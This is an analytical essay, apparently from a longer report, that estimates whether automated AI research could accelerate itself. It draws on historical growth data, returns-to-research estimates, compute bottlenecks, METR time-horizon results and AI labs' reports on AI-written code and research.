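The forecast of a doubling in weeks is fragile. It comes from Hanson's model with three growth modes, but his four-mode model fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. In the four-mode model, the latest doubling time is 15 years, one of the earlier speed-ups was only about fourfold, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years. Recent growth has also been slower than the three-mode model implies. Output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years in 2020, the midpoint of the transition to industry, but by Roodman's figures its last doubling took from 2000 to 2019.

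Researchers can't easily tell from the data whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. Roodman's model fits the long run well, but output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded at least 90% of its simulations from earlier data, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break. Kremer found a break in population growth at 1800 only when he left out the decades after 1960. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had built such a model doubted that sophisticated mathematics gives more insight than verbal debate when the data are so bad.

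The figures in Hanson's paper most relevant to intellectual progress are about science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. Important discoveries doubled about every 20 years. Journal counts are a crude measure of knowledge, but the figures suggest that science can grow much faster than the economy for a long time. Machine researchers could likewise advance rapidly for years before they had much effect on world output.

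### Jumps in particular technologies

Records for single technologies are better than estimates of ancient output, and they allow researchers to count abrupt jumps. AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at the old rate, made in five years, so it is a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

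One study examined 38 trends, mostly ones that looked likely to contain jumps. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and twelve had a robust jump of more than a hundred years. Ten events produced all of these large, robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
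| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | about 7,000 |
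| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several of these jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossings until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best liners. Someone who had followed both speed and range could have predicted the jump. AI could produce similar jumps if a system has to become reliable enough to finish a whole research project before its speed matters much.

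The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against, as the *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship, shows. It was a 400-year jump if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the sizes of Royal Navy warships fit a steeper curve that reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Growth may have stalled for lack of demand, since the *Great Eastern* lost money for its owners.

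Large, robust jumps were uncommon, with about a 0.1% chance of one in any year for the average trend, or roughly 1% in a decade. Because the researchers looked for cases likely to show discontinuities, the rate for technologies in general is probably lower. Even so, Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought. Large, robust ones accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, judged that 12 of 50 technologies had involved a "big" discontinuity.

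Large jumps in technology are rare, and AI Impacts saw no compelling reason to expect human-level AI to be an exception. Feedback loops are common, but few run fast enough and long enough to dominate everything else. Developers can copy a new AI system onto many computers at once, but they can do the same with a new audio player, which usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Intelligence might rest on one simple algorithm, but people have invented many simple things without causing large jumps.

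These replies work well against the claim that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, but less well against the claim that progress will accelerate. AI Impacts said the feedback argument could be strong if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth. Economists have since built such models, though the results depend heavily on the inputs. None of the historical technologies did the research that improved it, so we can infer little from their low rate of jumps about how fast a feedback loop in AI research would run.

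Changes in the rate of progress may be a better precedent than jumps. Grace found a sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those it coincided with a discontinuity. Printing is the closest case to a change in intellectual progress. Book production in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after the invention of the printing press it began doubling every 43 years. The jump in production at the time was not much larger than those in nearby centuries, so looking only for a jump would have missed most of the effect.

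### More researchers for the same progress

A trend can stay steady while the effort needed to maintain it rises greatly. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth rate in several fields with the number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

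The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace as at the start. Research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, fell by about 7% a year.

For chips, this evidence favors an intelligence explosion, although it sounds like strong evidence against one. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which is about five doublings of the transistor count for each doubling of effort. Because effort grew fairly steadily, cumulative research doubled about as often as yearly research, so *r* was about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

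Each doubling of the transistor count took about 14% more researcher-years than the last. Suppose each doubling had also doubled the research workforce. If the first doubling took two years, each later one would have taken only 57% as long as the one before, and the transistor count in the model would have become infinite in under five years. No manufacturer could build new factories that fast. The example also assumes that a chip with twice as many transistors does twice as much research, which was plainly untrue while people designed the chips and may not hold for AI.

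For the American economy as a whole, the same economists found much steeper diminishing returns. Research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s without raising the growth rate of productivity, which implies an *r* of only about 0.3. At that value, a thousandfold increase in research effort would eventually raise the level of productivity about ninefold. But productivity statistics miss much intellectual progress, including proofs and discoveries that businesses have not yet used, so the effect on knowledge could be larger.

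## Estimates of how AI progress responds to research effort

Most central estimates of *r* for AI software lie between 0.8 and 4, above the 0.3 for the American economy and below the 5 for computer chips. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 1, near the bottom of the range, so a modest change to the data can move an estimate across the threshold.

### Measuring efficiency and effort

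Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of AI software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, *r* is 1.5.

Efficiency usually means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. If this year's methods need a third of the computing power that last year's did, efficiency has tripled. MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* describes a study of more than 200 language models, which found that the computing power required fell by half every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). For image recognition, the halving time was about nine months.

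Most newer estimates show faster progress. Chan and colleagues use one in which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power, and finds that efficiency rose 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. This figure includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to solve problems and follow instructions, while the older study covered only the first stage of training. It also measures how little computing power developers need to match an existing model, which may be easier than building a more capable one.

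For an automated workforce, the cost of running a model matters more than the cost of training it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for better hardware. The estimate is based on the prices of models that anyone can download. Raw prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, but they also reflect cheaper chips and companies' pricing decisions.

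The choice among these figures largely determines *r*. Staff numbers at leading AI laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Using that rate as the growth rate of research effort gives the values in the last column.

| What became cheaper | Efficiency gain per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
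| Running downloadable models at a fixed score | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Training language models, newer estimate | 6.3 times | 2.1 |
| Matching an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 3.2 to 4.8 |

The column only illustrates how sensitive *r* is, because some of the efficiency figures come from years when staff numbers may have grown at a different rate.

### Estimates for three fields

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) fitted the standard growth equation to three fields of AI, measuring research effort by the number of papers published in each field. Their central estimates of *r* range from about 1.2 to 1.9. Language models have the highest estimate, 1.89, and the only 90% interval entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement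 learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, is 0.38 to 2.71.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort, partly because researchers in one field use ideas from others. Language models commonly use "residual connections", which let information skip past layers of a network, and work on computer vision contributed a lot to that idea. A count of language papers leaves out this work, but adding every vision paper would overstate the effort, since most have nothing to do with language.

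Whether this makes the estimate of *r* too high or too low depends on how fast the missing effort grew. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than research inside AI companies. If so, an estimate based only on the companies' staff and computers overstates the growth of effort and so understates *r*. Borrowing can also make the estimate too high. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case for a singularity when a field's progress comes from advances elsewhere.

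Computer chess has much better data, because the ratings of chess programs record progress year by year. The estimate for chess is 0.83 (95% interval roughly 0.53 to 1.12), which is in the range where progress slows down. Chess programs are very different from language models, so this is weak evidence about modern AI, but it comes from one of the best-measured cases.

Averaged over the three fields, Ho and Whitfill's estimates are 1.40 for λ, which is oddly high, and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as though each new researcher made the others more productive. Most models cap λ at 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic.

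The cause is that Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate of efficiency for these fields, with no year-by-year record. One average rate for efficiency and one for effort are enough to estimate the ratio λ/β, but not λ and β separately. A λ of 0.75 with a β of 0.54 would fit just as well as 1.40 with 1.01, since both give an *r* of about 1.39. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio is reliable even though the separate estimates aren't. A reliable ratio would be enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly.

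### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used the averaged values to project what would happen once AI does all AI research:

1. λ is larger than β by 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long.
2. For progress to become ten times as fast, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine.
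3. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and all nine take about 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If the pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite about two months later, so the end of the curve can't be taken literally. Even parts of the first 17 months are hard to believe, because the ninth doubling would take about two weeks, while a large training run can last three months.

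The projection is very sensitive to *r*. The table below varies only λ, with β fixed at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months. Nine doublings make the software 512 times as efficient.

| *r* | Second doubling | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 3.4 months | 17 months | 11 times the starting pace |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 3.4 years | unchanged |
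| 0.83 (as in chess) | 5.1 months | 5.7 years | a third |
| 0.46 | 6.6 months | 23 years | a thirtieth |

After the first two doublings, the top three rows are less than two months apart. Someone watching the start of fully automated research would have trouble telling them apart, especially if efficiency is still measured as roughly as it is now.

The uncertain value of λ also affects the timing. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.54, *r* is the same as in the top row, but each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and reaching a tenfold pace takes about 30 months, compared with about 23 months when λ is 1.

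The projection may also be too slow, because it starts from today's pace and so leaves out any immediate gain from replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of machines. But Chan and colleagues point out that past estimates of *r* come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some of the gains credited to software may have needed the extra chips, and if so, *r* would be lower when the supply of chips is fixed. Economists have also tested the equation against growth of a few percent a year, which is far from the conditions of this projection.

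### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A software intelligence explosion would greatly increase the supply of AI researchers without increasing the supply of chips for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill's second method tries to account for both researchers and chips. It uses OpenAI's records from late 2022 onwards, when spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They estimate from OpenAI's budget that computing power makes up about two-thirds of research spending, so they give its growth two-thirds of the weight. By this measure, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which gives an *r* of 0.96.

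That figure applies to a company whose staff and computers are both growing. If only the number of researchers can grow, and a 1% rise in research labour raises research effort by a third of 1%, the relevant *r* is a third as large. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, with the top of its range at 1.07, and the estimate for computer vision falls from 1.26 to 0.42. The averaged value falls from 1.39 to 0.46, as shown in the bottom row of the table above.

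The size of the cut depends on how much weight computing power deserves. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that weights computing power at 0.45 and labour at 0.55. With those weights, the estimate for language models stays above 1, at 1.04.

Both calculations assume that more thinking always adds something, even with the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested how easily researchers can replace computing power. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can substitute for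 chips well enough that the usual test of *r* applies. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu's two versions of the test gave opposite answers. The first counted all the computing power used for research. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. The second assumed that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies put a growing share of their money into computing, as though they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would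 mean no substitution at all.

The second result has a serious weakness. Companies don't usually disclose how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate in effect comes from changes in staff numbers. They warn that it could be badly wrong. The first result is also less secure than it looks, because the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated computing prices differently.

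One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind, so experiments keep pace with researchers. This reply holds only if small experiments are good enough. If experiments have to match the largest training runs, each one still takes as large a share of the laboratory's chips as before, because the same efficiency gain lets the laboratory train a more advanced model on those chips.

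A ceiling on research effort could also be high enough to allow a great deal of acceleration first. Forethought works through a case in which the elasticity is about 0.83. In that case, unlimited superhuman researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make software progress about 30 times as fast, but progress would not keep accelerating beyond that.

### Gains that depend on scale

Past gains in algorithmic efficiency may have depended on increases in computing power. In *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt older language models with and without certain innovations and compared them at different sizes. Most of the innovations they tested improved efficiency by a small factor that was the same at every model size, and together these gave less than a tenfold gain.

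Two changes accounted for 91% of the total gain at the largest scale studied. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from an older kind of network called an LSTM. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both help much more in large models than in small ones, so a researcher who had discovered the transformer in 2012 would have gained little from it on the computers of the day.

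Tadepalli calculates that gains that don't depend on scale came to only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 9% a year. If those were the only gains that could continue with a fixed stock of chips, *r* would be about 0.1, and automated research would slow down almost at once.

This is probably too pessimistic. An AI company that automated its research would have a very large stock of chips from the start, and could look for innovations that work well at that scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that dependence on scale counts against an explosion but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. Training runs don't grow enough in that time to inflate the measured gain much, whereas a comparison across eleven years mixes the effects of better algorithms and vastly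 bigger computers. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

The objection therefore weakens estimates based on long historical trends more than those based on recent company data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that dependence on scale can support a case for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

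### Signs of faster progress

Most of these estimates also assume that software has improved at a constant rate. The older study of language models found no sign of a speed-up or slowdown, and concluded that growth in computing power had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had. That no longer describes the leading companies well.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

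If outsiders overestimated the computing power behind these models, they probably underestimated how efficient the software had become. Correcting this would raise the numerator of *r*. The denominator may be higher too, since Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and much of it may have paid for the experiments that produced the better algorithms. Kaplan's statement is good evidence that software matters more than the older study suggested, but we can't infer from it how much research each improvement took.

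OpenAI's data show a sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed how well 13 OpenAI models that had completed the first stage of training predicted text from the company's codebase. The error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs, better algorithms or AI's own contribution to research could each produce this acceleration, and the curve alone doesn't distinguish between them. An earlier acceleration came with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds this earlier acceleration in several measures, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

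If efficiency did start growing faster, an average rate for the whole period understates recent progress. The effect on *r* again depends on whether research effort also started growing faster.

### Which measurement would help most

An explosion in Tadepalli's model requires two numbers to be above 1, one for the efficiency of AI researchers and one for how quickly AI learns new research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates both from published data.

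Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year by averaging four published rates, with half the weight on the falling cost of running models. Given the 2.4-fold growth in staff, the estimated returns to research effort are 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI succeeds at half the time, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli credits 46% of that growth to software and the rest to bigger training runs. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These figures give returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

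The capability figure rests on little data. The 60% is determined by only 15 of the 96 tasks, the ones that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours cuts the returns to about 1.4. So does assuming that progress on some research tasks can't make up at all for a lack of progress on others. Making both changes cuts them to about 0.5.

Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 random draws of the inputs. In 37%, efficiency alone prevented an explosion, and in 7%, capability alone did. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs and on the model itself.

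Whether a draw produced an explosion depended more on the rate of efficiency progress than on any other input. Explosions occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

The best single measurement would therefore be how quickly the leading companies are reducing the computing power their own models need to do a fixed set of research tasks. They could measure this by giving each new model the same tasks and recording how much computing power it uses to do them equally well. Outsiders now have to infer it from the price of running downloadable models on a few tests.

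An accurate efficiency figure would still not settle how much the experiment bottleneck limits progress, and cutting the figure threefold to account for a fixed supply of chips matters more than whether it is 1.2 or 1.9. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. The second test would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two answers, but at the largest scale it requires as much computing power as training a leading model, so few organisations could run it.

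Better records would also help. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how they allocate computing power, and includes a first snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. With several years of such figures from several companies, researchers would no longer have to assume that research always uses a third as much computing power as training, and they might finally be able to estimate λ and β separately.

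## Measurements of AI systems doing AI research

AI systems now write most of the code at some of the companies that build them, so Good's loop has begun, at least in the sense that machines help to make their successors. Many technologies have such a loop. For example, engineers use computers to design computer chips. An intelligence explosion requires a stronger loop. Tests of AI systems working alone measure what the systems can do, and company records measure how much people use them, but neither measures the speed of research, which also depends on everything else a laboratory needs.

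### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known test of AI systems working alone. To measure it, METR first pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then tries each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a fitted curve turns the results into a single number. The curve has roughly this form:

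success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* controls how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the system succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The curve hides how much success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, and the system usually works several times faster.

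The 131-day doubling time since 2023 comes from a suite of 228 tasks and amounts to about sevenfold growth a year. METR (2026) found that horizons doubled every 196 days since 2019, or 3.6-fold growth a year. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, because an older, smaller suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

Progress in early 2026 was faster than one experienced forecaster expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for that figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks too long for the model to complete.

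By May, METR's suite had few tasks long enough to test the most capable models. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored above 16 hours, a range in which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

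Errors in the human task times affect the horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. In a March note, METR (2026) had suggested that correcting for noisy task times might instead lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%. The trend is therefore fairly secure, but the difference between a 12-hour horizon and a 16-hour one is too small to rely on.

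AI progress may also be accelerating even if the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length made almost no difference to its difficulty. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If the later doublings are harder but take the same amount of time, the systems are improving faster than before on Fithian's scale of difficulty.

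If a 16-hour horizon in April 2026 kept doubling every 131 days, it would reach 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, around mid-2028. At the slower rate since 2019, it would take a year longer. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. However, METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check, and most research projects have none of these features.

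*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, extends the test to much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Designing useful evaluations is part of AI research, so the first failure is direct evidence that AI research still needs people for some of its work.

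### Tests on research problems

Other tests use problems from AI research. PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training, the later stages of training a model. Chan and colleagues cite it and METR's results as evidence that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. In 2023, the best systems could complete only tasks that take experts a few seconds.

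In the April 2026 study *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, AI systems working by themselves found better ways than human experts did to train a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. This problem matters for AI safety because people may have to supervise systems more capable than they are. It is a real research problem, but it suits machines unusually well because an AI researcher can try a training method, measure the resulting model and try again.

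The same pattern appears in the companies' tests of their own models. According to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, such as the speed of a training program. The models do much worse at complex debugging, where the first difficulty is working out what has gone wrong.

Some evidence suggests that models' judgement is improving too. Anthropic compared its models' choices of what to do next in a research project with its researchers' choices. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project someone else started is easier than choosing the project, but researchers spend much of their time choosing next steps.

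A good benchmark score can overstate how useful an AI system's work is. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study which found that project maintainers would have rejected many of the code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark.

### Whether people work faster with AI

In a 2025 randomised trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, AI tools from early that year slowed experienced open-source programmers by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The programmers' familiarity with the code may have given them an advantage that METR's time horizon leaves out. The contractors whose times set the human baseline for that metric are more like new employees, who have to learn how a project works before they can change it.

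The trial is now mostly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. In May 2026 METR published a survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that its own staff estimated a productivity gain of about four times from Mythos Preview.

These are people's own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. To make these estimates, people have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, including work they would never have attempted without it. The rise since 2025 is too large to dismiss, but the survey can't replace a new trial.

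### What the companies report

According to Anthropic's records, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

A second measure covers more than code. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes the same figure as the share of work that Claude "leads". The speed of the change may be more informative than the level, because a company has some freedom in defining "leads", but that freedom could explain a 26-fold rise in five months only if the definition changed during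 that time.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. It published a longer account, *Research acceleration*, in September. That month the programmer Willison (2026) discussed a chart showing the daily cost of the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents, which rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Willison guessed that a jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

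At $600 a day, a researcher would use about $150,000 of AI in a working year. This figure doesn't measure what the company gets in return, though a company that spends this much presumably expects a lot. A laboratory could also spend more because its researchers are trying out a new model, or because it hasn't limited their use.

### From a share of the work to the speed of research

None of these numbers measures how many times faster AI makes research. Suppose a laboratory used to complete 100 equally valuable pieces of work a month, and AI now completes another 35 without taking up anyone's time. AI's share is 35 out of 135, or 26%, and the laboratory is 1.35 times as productive. If the extra 35 are jobs nobody did before because they were hardly worth doing, AI's share is still 26% but research is barely faster. The gain could also exceed 1.35 times, because AI helps people with the other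 74%.

An eightfold rise in lines of code has the same ambiguity, and Amdahl's law limits its effect. If writing code took 40% of an engineer's time and AI makes that part eight times as fast, the whole job gets done 1.5 times as fast. The engineer still has to decide what to build and check that it works.

Even a real gain in each person's productivity would produce a smaller gain in research, because laboratories also need computing power for experiments. If labour has a weight of one-third in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's budget, making everyone four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, the factor is about 2.1.

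### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI systems can make AI progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and computing power. This is a stricter test than whether AI speeds up research. It also differs from full automation, which doesn't guarantee acceleration.

To estimate how far away this point is, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The calculation follows the loop through one round:

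1. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
2. Software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so each doubling of efficiency has required roughly a doubling of research effort.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, which works out at about 15% a point.

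They then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's engineers are now four times as productive, their productivity has risen by an average of about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%, so the loop is a bit more than half as strong as it needs to be.

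The result depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. In the table below, the threshold is a strength of 1. The first row is Cunningham and colleagues' own calculation, and each other row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity gain, spread evenly over 16 points | 9% | 0.56 |
| The same gain, with labour one-third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 |
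| Software efficiency growing tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 1.18 |
| Productivity rising from 1.5 to 4 times in the last 6 points | 18% | 1.06 |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first, because the fourfold figure describes people's own work and leaves out experiments. The tenfold rate in the third row is a published estimate that covers all stages of training. Using that rate alone is too generous, because research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold lately, given that the share of research computing OpenAI spends on coding models rose 100-fold.

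The last row is hypothetical, but it shows a real weakness in the method. An average over 16 points would hide a recent rise in the gain per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think that gain is probably increasing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration but could reach one in the near future. Their paper supports the second conclusion better than the first. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

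### Anthropic's doubled pace

In November 2026, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, METR's staff published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They had interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, staff numbers, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

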